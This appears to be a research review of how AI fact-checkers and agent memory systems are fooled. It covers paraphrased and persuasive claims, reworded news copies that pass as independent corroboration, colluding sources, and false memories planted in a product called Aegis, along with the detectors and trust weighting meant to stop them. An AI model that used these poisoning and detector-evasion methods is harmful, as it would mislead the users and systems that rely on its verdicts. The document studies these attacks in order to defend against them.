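InternVL3 2B labels claims "supported" more than 80% of the time, both when the evidence supports them and when it refutes them, so rewording a claim has little effect on the verdict. A low rate of changed verdicts is useful only if the verifier is also accurate.

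Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy mostly stayed about the same and does not show how often individual answers changed. In one case, a model rejected a true claim in all ten runs when the claim began "The results indicated that there were more bacterial categories". It accepted the claim in nine of ten runs when the opening was reworded to "The results suggested that a greater number of bacterial categories were observed".

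Cautious wording had the most consistent effect, making all eleven models 2 to 9 percentage points more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted. Some of this is reasonable, since "about 30%" is easier to support than "30%". Wu and colleagues therefore removed the rewrites that put a hedge directly before a number or comparison, and the effect hardly changed in the one model they checked.

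These percentages probably overstate the effect of wording alone. Human reviewers found that the rewrite kept the meaning in only 81.8% of their judgments, so some verdicts should have changed. The reviewers disagreed a lot, with one seeing a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. Wu and colleagues also don't report a second round of verdicts on the unchanged claims, in which some would have changed by chance. If a model answers "supported" 60% of the time on a claim, two sets of ten runs will give different verdicts at least a quarter of the time. Most claims were not this close, but the study can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

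None of the rewrites was designed to deceive the verifier, so an attacker who makes repeated attempts could succeed far more often than these rates.

### Accuracy with and without evidence

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, tested neutral paraphrases on verifiers that saw either the claim alone or the claim with the correct evidence. They trained three models on each of two collections of claims about facts in Wikipedia, FEVER and FEVEROUS, and had a language model paraphrase the test claims. This table gives the accuracy on FEVER, where half the 6,666 test claims were false:

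| Verifier | Claim alone: original, paraphrased | With correct evidence: original, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.4%, 75.7% | 94.3%, 91.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.8%, 77.7% | 90.3%, 86.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.4%, 80.1% | 91.4%, 87.6% |

Evidence raised accuracy by 7 to 16 points and reduced the accuracy lost to paraphrasing from 4–6 points to 3–4. On FEVEROUS, whose claims are about three times as long, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points with or without evidence. Leite and colleagues had people check their persuasive rewrites but report no such check on the neutral paraphrases, so a few of these may have changed the meaning.

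When the team instead rewrote claims in a persuasive style, evidence cut the share of false FEVER claims that newly passed as true from 31% to 7%, but raised the share of true claims newly rejected from 22% to 39%. An attacker who could test 15 persuasive versions of each claim and choose the most damaging one reduced accuracy to between 13% and 35%, even with the correct evidence.

A verifier that sees only the claim has to rely on its memory and the claim's wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this kind of memory in ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained small classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked almost perfectly on plainly worded statements, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for the model they examined most closely. Performance fell further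 the more they altered the statements by adding typos, inverting the word order or translating them, and the drop was larger for statements that were less predictable to the model. The larger models were no more robust. This suggests that a model's grasp of a fact depends partly on having seen it in similar words, so a verifier that relies on memory may share some of the weakness of a filter for known wordings.

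### When the system has to find the evidence

In practice, a verifier has to search for the correct evidence, and that search also depends on wording. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measures this for questions, though not for claims. A language model reworded questions from six collections, and an embedding search fetched five documents for each version. The average overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the documents fetched for two versions of a question was only 27% to 52%. An overlap of 33% means that two lists of five share about half their documents.

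On one collection of trivia questions, answers to differently worded versions of the same question agreed 78% of the time, as judged by a language model. When every version received the same documents, agreement rose to 89%. Differences in retrieval therefore accounted for about half the disagreement in that test. The rest came from the answering model's sensitivity to wording, since it always chose its most likely next word and chance played no part. The proposed fix trains the model to give similar answers to all versions of a question, which improves consistency. On open-ended questions, where the training doesn't use a correct answer, it could also make a model repeat the same mistake more consistently.

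Poor evidence can make a model less accurate at checking claims than no evidence. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, gave two Llama models the same claims with and without the results of a word-based search. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model received the search results.

| Collection | Claims | Evidence searched | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
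|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | real-world claims | web pages | +21.6 | +6.8 |
| ClimateFEVER | climate claims | Wikipedia | +3.9 | +20.1 |
| SciFact | written by experts | scientific abstracts | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| ClimateCheck | social media posts | scientific abstracts | −24.4 | −19.4 |

Posts in ClimateCheck have the least word overlap with the correct abstracts, averaging 0.047 compared with 0.087 to 0.122 in the other collections. The search also has to cover 394,269 abstracts. An informal rewording of a scientific claim can therefore keep the search from finding the evidence, even if it doesn't affect how well the verifier judges the evidence it receives.

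Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, because replacing the search results with the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. But poor retrieval can't fully explain the results on ClimateCheck. The correct evidence added 14 or 15 points there, less than the search results had taken away, so both models still did better with no evidence. This is likely because many of the answers can be guessed from the wording of the posts. A simple classifier given only the words of the claim got 60% right, more than any system that used evidence. An attacker could easily fool such a classifier by writing a false claim in the style of a true one.

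Giving a model more evidence doesn't necessarily make its fact-checking more accurate. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as the prompt gets longer and depends on where in the prompt the relevant passage appears.

One precaution is to make the system abstain when it can't cite evidence for its verdict. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) has a language model assess each retrieved passage separately, then applies fixed rules to the verdict. It keeps a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if at least one passage agrees with it with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and "supported" also requires the evidence to cover what the claim asserts. If some passages support the claim and others refute it, the verdict has to be "conflicting evidence". A verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information".

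For claims with words such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who made the statement and when. This addresses the loss of context that makes triples unreliable. But the confidence scores come from a language model, so misleading wording can affect them too. The rules described here would also accept a verdict based on several passages that all repeat one mistaken report.

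## Reworded news reports counted as separate sources

Several passages that support the same claim may all come from one report, and this is common in the news. Metales and colleagues took a random sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, published by 6,877 outlets, and compared the first 2,000 characters of each using five-word sequences. They found a near-copy at another outlet for 37,705 articles, or 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contains only about 28% of the full collection and so leaves out the matching copies of many articles.

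The linked articles form 12,243 chains, groups in which every article is a near-copy of at least one other. Most chains involve two outlets, but 165 involve more than ten. The team labelled 150 linked pairs by the reason for the match:

| Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets belong to one owner and share articles | 40 |
| One outlet licensed the text, such as a column | 22 |
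| Both outlets reproduced a press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished another's article | 1 |
| No copying (the pages share standard text, such as a login notice) | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and agreed for every pair on whether the articles depended on each other. Deleting lines that occur in at least 20 articles removed 24 of the 27 false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%.

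Journalists who follow a two-source rule would count each of these chains as one source. A program can do the same for most ordinary reprints, and the detector links 92% of lightly edited ones. But it missed every article that phi4 (a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft), Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded for the test. The median edited reprint had a Jaccard similarity of 0.81 to its original, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for the rewrites. Anyone can therefore use a language model to turn one false story into what looks like a dozen separate reports.

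### What a copy should count for

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each report is right 65% of the time. After one report in favour, the claim has a 65% chance of being true, or odds of 0.65/0.35, about 1.86 to 1. Each further independent, agreeing report multiplies the odds by 1.86, so three reports give 6.4 to 1 (86%) and ten give 488 to 1 (99.8%). If the other nine are reworded copies of the first, the chance that the claim is true is still 65%.

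Many reports are only partly independent of each other. For example, two journalists who interview the same witness will both repeat the witness's mistakes, but each may make mistakes of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much weight to give such reports. They measure dependence as the correlation between whether one report from a source is right and whether another report from that source is right. The last column applies their weights to the example above.

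| Dependence | Three agreeing reports from one source are worth | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 reports | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 report | 65% |

A rule that counts each source once is thus right for exact copies but discards some evidence in every other case.

Shao and colleagues then gave language models six reports from two sources, along with the reliability and dependence figures. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but 3 of 5,952 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, over-counted, giving three exact copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports. Telling Haiku to use only the earliest report from each source cut its mean squared error on exact copies from 0.031 to 0.001. When the reports were independent, the same instruction raised the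 two stronger models' error from almost zero to 0.044, because they followed it and ignored good evidence.

The strongest models can evidently do this calculation when given the numbers, but news reports don't state how much they depend on one another. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, compared with all 998 for both models when they had the numbers. Not all of the mismatches are errors, because the exact answer used figures that the descriptions left out.

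### How models judge repeated reports

Metales and colleagues gave no such figures to the four models they tested, all older or smaller than Opus 5.5. The models read short reports from invented outlets, then judged claims such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". The people are also invented, so the models can't know the answer, and they accepted at most 1% of the claims without a report. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted as true. The reports came from three different outlets unless otherwise marked.

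| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table naming the shared source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
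| Three wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The experiment therefore measures how much repetition persuades a model, not how well the model detects lies.

Llama and phi4 treated copies much like confirmations. Going from one report to three copies changed phi4's answer from false to true on 55 claims and from true to false on none. Gemini Pro's increase from 64% to 76% could be chance, but its increase from 76% for identical copies to 100% for different wordings is too large to be chance. Rewording a false report thus hides the copies from a word-based detector and makes them more convincing to the strongest judge in the test.

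The team also let models answer "unsure", since a choice between only "true" and "false" leaves no way to express doubt. With one report, phi4 answered "true" 33% of the time and "unsure" 68% of the time, but with three copies it answered "true" 96% of the time. Gemini Pro answered "true" for 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and all of them after three differently worded versions.

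Adding more identical copies eventually lowered acceptance of the false claims. With ten copies, the rate was 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4, well below the rates for three. Excluding the phi4 replies that were cut off by a limit on answer length only raises its rate to 61%. Crediting three identical copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News also lowered acceptance, to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini Pro. When the three copies were worded differently but credited to the same outlets, the rates were 95% and 97%, so an attacker who rewords the copies avoids this drop.

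### Why a note about the source can block true news

The obvious remedy is to add a note telling the model that the reports share one source. The note had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. It had some effect on Gemini Flash, whose acceptance fell to 20% with ten copies, but a similar note on differently worded reports had almost no effect on Flash.

Gemini Pro responded too strongly. It accepted about 64% of the claims after a single report, and it should have accepted about as many after three copies of that report, which provide the same evidence. Instead, it accepted none of them, and none of the true claims about invented people. A correct label saying that several papers carry the same agency story could therefore make such a model reject accurate news.

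The forced choice exaggerates this problem. When Gemini Pro could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, compared with 89% of claims with one unlabelled report. An operator who holds uncertain claims for later would lose much less than one who rejects them.

A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any of the four models, so an attacker gains little by adding one. An attacker trying to suppress a true story could do better by labelling its real confirmations as rewrites, since this type of note lowered Gemini Pro's acceptance of differently worded reports from 100% to 36%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when the claim is unverified.

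### Repetition against the type of source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and products, with each claim credited to an invented source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

Repeating the less credible version reversed this preference, and the repeated text mattered far more than the number of people behind it. When two social media users each repeated a fact that contradicted a government source, the models' preference shifted towards the users by an average of 34 percentage points. When the same user appeared twice with the same text, it shifted by 30 points, although there was no second source. When the fact appeared once but was credited to both users, it shifted by only 6 points.

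Metales and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B accepted no claims after three copies from one outlet. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Schuster and colleagues that the same model also favoured a repeated source. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. Schuster and colleagues had models choose between two conflicting facts, so a slight preference for the repeated one was enough to decide the answer, whereas Metales and colleagues asked about one claim that the model could reject.

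Instructing the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a fact was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%. As a side effect, the model's preference for government sources over unattributed text shrank from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

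The effect of repetition also varies between models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four small models simulated social media feeds in which one statement appeared five times, then asked them to rate its truth from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the rating by about one point for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and not at all for GPT-5-nano. Qwen also rated repeated statements 1.2 points more important, so it seems to rate familiar text higher in general rather than treat repetition as evidence of truth.

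A model can recognize that a fact about a source matters and still not use it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this by swapping the track records of two sources that disagreed. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap did not change its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time and always switched to the source that now had the better record. Varying whether the reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one, probably because track records already determined its choices.

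In medicine, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models give too much credit to several papers about one clinical trial even when they identify the papers as coming from the same trial. One of its test cases has two reports on ProMISe, a trial of treatment for septic shock, and one on ARISE, a separate trial of the same treatment. A program could link the two ProMISe reports whatever their wording because they carry the same trial registration number, but news stories rarely have a comparable identifier.

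### Looking for new names instead of shared words

Since notes are unreliable, Metales and colleagues looked for a way to detect reworded copies and remove them before the model reads the evidence. A rewrite changes most of the words but usually keeps the names, dates and figures. A reporter who covers the same event separately tends to bring in new ones, such as another witness. Their entity-novelty test therefore measures what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later report *r* are missing from an earlier report *o*:

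N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

E(r) is the set of these items in the later report, *r*, and E(r) \ E(o) is the subset that does not appear in the earlier report, *o*. The test treats *r* as a copy if the result is below 0.4.

Suppose an earlier report says that a fire at Harlow Mill in Leeds injured 12 people on Monday, according to the fire chief, Anna Reed. This report contains five items. The table shows four invented later reports, with new items in italics.

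| Later report | Items | Novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | Harlow Mill, Leeds, 12, Monday, Anna Reed, *West Yorkshire* | 1/6 = 0.17 | copy |
| Separate reporting | Harlow Mill, Leeds, Monday, *Tom Hale*, *6 am*, *St James's Hospital*, *9* | 4/7 = 0.57 | separate |
| Rewrite with invented details | Harlow Mill, Leeds, 12, Monday, Anna Reed, *Mark Dunn*, *Friday*, *£2 million*, *30* | 4/9 = 0.44 | separate |
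| Denial by Anna Reed | Harlow Mill, Leeds, 12, Monday, Anna Reed | 0/5 = 0 | copy |

The last row shows that the test, like the word-overlap scores, can't detect when a report reverses a claim, because a denial can repeat every name in the claim. A system that keeps only the earliest report would then discard the denial as a copy.

The test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, 90% of those by Gemini Flash and 81% of those by Llama 3.2. All three models were instructed to keep every name and number, which makes the rewrites easier to detect. Two of the researchers also identified 100 pairs of articles in which different outlets had independently reported the same event, and the test wrongly flagged only one pair.

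Simpler methods came close to the novelty test at telling rewrites from independent reports. The AUROC was 0.98 for the novelty test, 0.98 for TF-IDF (a comparison of shared words that gives rare words more weight) and 0.97 for the best embedding model, and these differences could be due to chance. TF-IDF probably matched the novelty test because names are often the rarest words in an article.

When every method could flag 5% of the noisy comparison set, the novelty test caught 91% of the phi4 rewrites, compared with 64% for TF-IDF and 75% for the best embedding model. The size of this advantage is uncertain because only 11 of the 40 comparison pairs checked by hand were independent reports of the same event. Dropping the quotations from the novelty test did not make it worse.

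Invented details weaken the test, as in the third row of the example. When phi4 was told to add three or four plausible names, numbers, places or quotes, the share of rewrites caught fell from 91% to 74%. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 would catch 86%, but would also flag 5 of the 100 independent reports instead of 1.

The novelty test does much worse on rewriting by journalists. Of 63 pairs of real articles that drew on the same source, it caught only 17%, because a reporter who adapts an agency story or press release usually adds names and figures. The ordinary word-sequence score separated these pairs from independent reports much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with about 0.6 for the novelty test, because some of the articles kept long passages unchanged. An operator therefore needs both methods, and even then will count many derived articles as separate sources.

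### One missed copy is enough

Metales and colleagues then simulated a stream of reports for a small language model that keeps training on the claims it accepts. Each false claim had one original report and ten copies. Half the true claims came from a single source, and the rest from two or three.

Accepting a claim after three reports was the worst rule they tried. It let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains instead let in 57% of the copied lies, even though the detector linked 92% of copies correctly. If it catches each copy with probability 0.92, independently of the others, it catches all ten with probability 0.92¹⁰, or 0.43. The chance that it misses at least one is therefore

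1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

The rule requires only two sources, and a single copy that the detector misses counts as the second. An attacker can improve the odds by sending more copies. With 30, the chance that the detector misses at least one rises to 92%. To keep that chance below 5% with ten copies, the detector would have to catch about 99.5% of all copies. The rule also rejects every true claim that only one source has reported.

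The novelty test's misses may not be independent. The team had phi4 write ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, and the test missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses were independent, at least one rewrite would get through for 46% of the articles. The actual figure was 15%, because the misses were concentrated in a few articles. When the rewrites included invented details, the test missed 20% of them, and at least one got through for half the articles, compared with 90% if the misses were independent. Whether a rewrite gets through seems to depend more on the story than on chance, but 20 articles and one rewriting model are a small basis for a general estimate.

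Another option is to show a judge only the earliest report from each chain instead of counting reports. In the simulation, with the word-sequence detector, this reduced the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from 57% to 33% and the share that Gemini Pro accepted from 63% to 47%. Gemini Flash improved least, from 75% to 65%, because it usually accepted a claim after seeing a single report. For each of the four judges, acceptance of true claims fell by no more than 4.2 percentage points on average.

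### Real articles with inserted claims

The simulation drew the detectors' decisions at random, using their measured error rates. Metales and colleagues next inserted a claim below the first line of each of 15,084 real news articles and rewrites, then ran the actual detectors on them. A report joined a chain if either the word-sequence score or the novelty test matched it to an earlier report. The table gives the share of claims accepted, with two judges and with the rule that requires two chains.

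| Claims | phi4: all reports, then one per chain | Llama 3.2: all reports, then one per chain | Two chains, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51%, 49% | 34%, 24% | 50% |
| False, with reprints | 57%, 9% | 56%, 7% | 1% |
| False, with rewrites | 67%, 14% | 62%, 9% | 10% |
| False, with rewrites and invented details | 67%, 34% | 62%, 25% | 45% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62%, 61% | 30%, 30% | 99% |

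The improvement on rewrites comes entirely from the novelty test. The word-sequence detector linked none of the 10,260 reworded copies, so with that detector alone the judge would have received the same evidence as before.

Removing copies reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. Llama's share fell by about 10 points, which was nearly a third of the true claims it had been accepting. Repetition had made Llama more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones, so removing the copies made it reject more of both.

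The result for reprints is partly circular. The team had used the word-sequence detector to find the chains of reprints, so that detector was almost certain to link them again. The two detectors together linked 99.9% of these copies, whereas the word-sequence detector linked 92% of separately edited reprints. The rewrites don't have this problem, because phi4 produced them without reference to either detector. But the test used the same 20 sets of rewrites for all the false claims, and the judges read only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence. A test on claims that occur naturally in the news would be more convincing.

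The two-chain rule did better here than in the simulation because a copy could join a chain by matching any earlier copy, which made detection good enough for counting to work. Against plain rewrites, the rule did as well as phi4, accepting 10% of the lies and 50% of the true claims. But it accepted 45% of the lies with invented details, and it failed almost completely against colluding sources.

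### Sources that collude

Colluding sources agree on a false claim, but each writes its own story. Nothing is copied, so neither detector has anything to find, and removing copies still leaves the judge with both reports. Collusion differs from rewriting only in degree, since an attacker who adds enough invented details to a rewrite produces two stories that share little except the claim. An attacker can fake corroboration in an agent's memory in much the same way.

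A better text detector would not solve this problem. Bara (2026) argues in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no program that sees only the reports can, in general, distinguish repetition from independent confirmation. The same two reports could come from two witnesses or from one witness and a copyist. These cases call for different conclusions, but a program that sees only the reports has to give the same answer in both.

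Bara also tested this with language-model agents that wrote reports on invented documents. One method compared the reports' text to estimate how many separate groups they formed. Rewording the reports changed the estimate by 1.4 groups, while quadrupling the number of original documents changed it by only 0.04, so the method measured similarity and hardly responded to dependence between reports. Ignoring dependence altogether made the conclusions far too confident. As the number of reports on a single document rose from 1 to 32, the share of estimated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%.

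A system needs information from outside the text to estimate dependence better. Metales and colleagues suggest the clues that journalists use, such as agency credits, who owns the outlets, shared mistakes, and whether one story appeared a few hours after another. They have not tested these clues. An attacker can choose when to publish and which credits to print, but ownership records are harder to fake.

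Even knowing exactly which reports depend on one another would not establish whether a claim is true, because ten reporters working separately can make the same mistake and a single report can be right. To establish whether a claim is true, a system needs a source it already has reason to trust. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, tested this by taking claims that contradicted a model's knowledge and checking them against trusted sources. No lie passed this check as long as the attacker could not add to those sources. When the attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies, those lies passed, and the system did worse than the judge would have done alone.

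## Plain false statements in an AI agent's memory

Trusted sources seldom cover the information an AI agent keeps in its memory. For example, no reference work lists how many Spotify playlists a user has, so the agent depends on its own notes. A false note can mislead the agent in every later session about the same subject.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how much damage such notes do to Aegis, an open-source memory product from Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs. The test used LongMemEval, a public benchmark that hides the answer to each question somewhere in about 50 chat sessions. Aegis stores each exchange between user and assistant as one memory, which makes roughly 250 memories per question. It passes the 15 highest-ranked memories to Claude Sonnet 5, which has to answer from them or admit that it can't.

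For 120 of the questions, a language model made up a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that state it, reusing the question's key words. In one, the user asks how many playlists they have on Spotify, and the assistant answers 15, when the true number is 20. This added 360 false memories, about 1.2% of the store. None contains an instruction, and nobody adjusted the wording by testing it against the search.

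Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, or from 102 correct answers to 36. A false memory ranked first for every question. False memories made up 20% of those fetched, which means all three reached the model every time.

Karunanidhi reports the damage as utility retained, the accuracy under attack divided by the accuracy of the clean memory. Here it is 0.300/0.850, or 35%. The attack success rate alone can be misleading, because a useless memory that never returns anything has an attack success rate of zero. Utility retained is also incomplete, because a wrong answer and an "I don't know" lower it equally, although the wrong answer usually does more harm.

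### Four screening stages

Aegis screens every memory before storing it:

1. Input validation checks the text's length and encoding and the structure of any attached data.
2. A search for sensitive data looks for passwords, access keys and card numbers, which the store should not keep.
3. A set of rules looks for injected instructions, meaning commands to the model planted in text that it will read, such as an order to ignore its earlier instructions.
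4. A language model classifies some of the texts, including everything from an untrusted channel. Aegis refuses a text if the classifier is at least 80% confident that it is an attack. At lower confidence it may add a flag but still stores the text.

Karunanidhi tested the stages on direct injections, indirect injections (commands hidden in tool output), and harmless sentences full of words that injection detectors react to. The table shows the share of each type that Aegis flagged as it applied more stages.

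| Stages in use | Direct injections | Indirect injections | Harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 and 2 | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The rules written for injections caught no indirect injections. The 62% came from the search for sensitive data, because many of the planted commands contained text that looked like a password. The paper's abstract reports the 83% recall with a false positive rate of 1.5%, but that is the rate without the classifier. With the classifier, the rate is 3.5%, which is still low compared with the 42.8% of harmless sentences flagged by two of the other detectors.

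The same pipeline rejected none of the 360 false memories. It rejected 109 of the 124,462 genuine exchanges in the full benchmark because they seemed to contain passwords.

The 83% and the zero don't quite measure the same thing, since one counts flags and the other refusals. A more serious limitation is that no stage checks for false claims, so a result of zero is hardly surprising and doesn't by itself show that a better screen would also fail. Karunanidhi supports that conclusion only by argument.

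### Whether falsity shows in the wording

The sentence "You have 15 playlists on Spotify" is true of some users and false of others. As with the copied news reports, a program that reads only the text has to give the same verdict for both. Its recall on such sentences therefore equals its false positive rate, so it can't catch more false statements without also rejecting more true ones. Rewording the sentences doesn't change this, because the program has no list of known falsehoods for a paraphrase to evade.

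The argument is sound for private facts that an honest writer and an attacker would put in the same words, but weaker for public facts. A classifier built on a language model could probably identify as false the claim that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level, though it would be using knowledge from outside the text, which Karunanidhi agrees would help.

An attacker's texts can also differ from honest ones in ways unrelated to their truth. Users rarely ask an assistant for a fact about their own account and get an answer with no indication of its source. Three exchanges that repeat one number are the kind of cluster that GuardRAG looks for in a document collection. A detector trained on such patterns might well have caught some of the 360. But the attacker can change the patterns, and *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that someone who plants enough similar entries can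 make them the norm that a detector compares other entries to.

Another option is to compare a new statement with what the agent already knows. In *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a language model rates five times how well the available context supports a new fact, and the gate stores the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7 out of 1. To test the gate, Zhang and Li took facts from two collections of real conversations and changed one detail in each, so that "Caroline moved from Sweden" became "Caroline moved from Germany". They then gave the gate equal numbers of true and false versions.

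| Conversations | Pairs | True facts stored | False share of what the gate stored | False facts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 50 | 58% | 34.1% | 70% |
| MSC | 41 | 93% | 36.7% | 46% |

The last column follows from the others. On LoCoMo, for example, the gate stored 29 true facts and 15 false ones. These results are modest, even though the test favoured the gate because Zhang and Li had already put the true version of every fact into memory. A false statement on a subject the memory doesn't cover would not contradict any stored fact.

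An attacker can also divide a claim among several memories. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three remarks: a company has two systems for releasing software, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address. Each is plausible, but together they send the agent's work to the attacker's server. In tests on 1,227 cases, checking new memories for consistency substantially reduced attacks that used a single false record, but did not reliably stop divided claims or memories that matter only in a particular situation, such as preparing a month-end report. Without a defence, the ten models tested followed the poisoned memory in 55% to 67% of cases.

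### How much similarity trust can outweigh

If false statements get into the store, the ranking has to keep them away from the model. Aegis gives every memory a trust value according to the channel it came through. The value is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages and tool results, 0.5 for unknown ones, 0.7 for internal ones such as the user's own conversations, and up to 1 for the system itself. It depends only on provenance, so an untrusted memory may be perfectly accurate. When the agent searches its memory, Aegis ranks the candidates by

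score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + terms for age, past usefulness and other records of origin

where w_s and w_t are the weights for similarity and trust. Suppose an untrusted memory has similarity s_u to the question, an internal one has similarity s_i, and the remaining terms are equal. The untrusted memory ranks higher if

w_s × s_u > w_s × s_i + w_t × 0.7

Subtracting w_s × s_i from both sides and dividing by w_s gives

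s_u − s_i > 0.7 × w_t / w_s

The right-hand side is the margin, the largest lead in similarity that trust can outweigh. Aegis shipped with w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, so the margin was 0.7 × 0.15/0.60 = 0.175. The false memories echoed the questions, so their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the true evidence, well above the margin. Karunanidhi then tried w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35, which raise the margin to 0.544.

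The next table shows an example ranking calculation that leaves out the smaller terms. The similarities are made up, but the false statement's 0.32 lead over the true evidence is a measured value.

| Memory | Channel | Similarity | Score, shipped weights | Score, stronger trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | untrusted | 0.85 | 0.510 + 0 = 0.510 | 0.383 + 0 = 0.383 |
| True evidence | internal | 0.53 | 0.318 + 0.105 = 0.423 | 0.239 + 0.245 = 0.484 |
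| Another remark on the subject | internal | 0.40 | 0.240 + 0.105 = 0.345 | 0.180 + 0.245 = 0.425 |
| The same true evidence from a web page | untrusted | 0.53 | 0.318 + 0 = 0.318 | 0.239 + 0 = 0.239 |

With the shipped weights, the false statement comes first. With the stronger trust weight, it falls behind both internal memories. The measured results follow the same pattern:

| Setting | Accuracy | Utility retained | False share of fetched memories | Questions with a false memory ranked first |
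|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean memory | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust ranking | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, stronger trust weight | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped setting got two more questions right than no defence, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The derivation would have predicted this failure before any test, and Karunanidhi admits choosing the weight by intuition.

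The stronger weight helped, but nearly half the memory's value was still missing. At a false share of 8.8%, about 1.3 of the three false memories still reached the model for each question. They rarely ranked first any more, but the model receives every memory ranked in the top fifteen.

### True evidence from an untrusted channel

In this experiment, only the false memories carried the untrusted label, so the label alone was enough to identify them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which also ranks documents by a combination of provenance and relevance, has the same problem. Its experiments gave sources already tagged as poisoned a provenance score of 0.1 and clean sources a score of 1.

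Karunanidhi therefore ran two more tests. In one, harmless untrusted memories made up 18.7% of the store and false ones 1.2%, so about 94% of the untrusted material was harmless. The stronger weight still raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. But none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so the system lost nothing by ignoring them.

The other test had no false statements, but the exchanges that contained the answers were labeled untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 (103 of 120 questions) without trust ranking to 0.0417 (5 of 120) with the stronger weight. With that weight, none of the evidence reached the model for any question. The model declined to answer in 96.2% of cases instead of inventing something.

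In the worked ranking, evidence from a web page scores 0.239 under the stronger weight. An internal memory gets 0.245 from its trust value alone, so it would rank above that evidence even with a similarity of zero. A false statement from the same web page scores 0.383 because its author worded it like the question. The stronger weight therefore does more harm to honest evidence from untrusted sources than to the false statements it was meant to stop.

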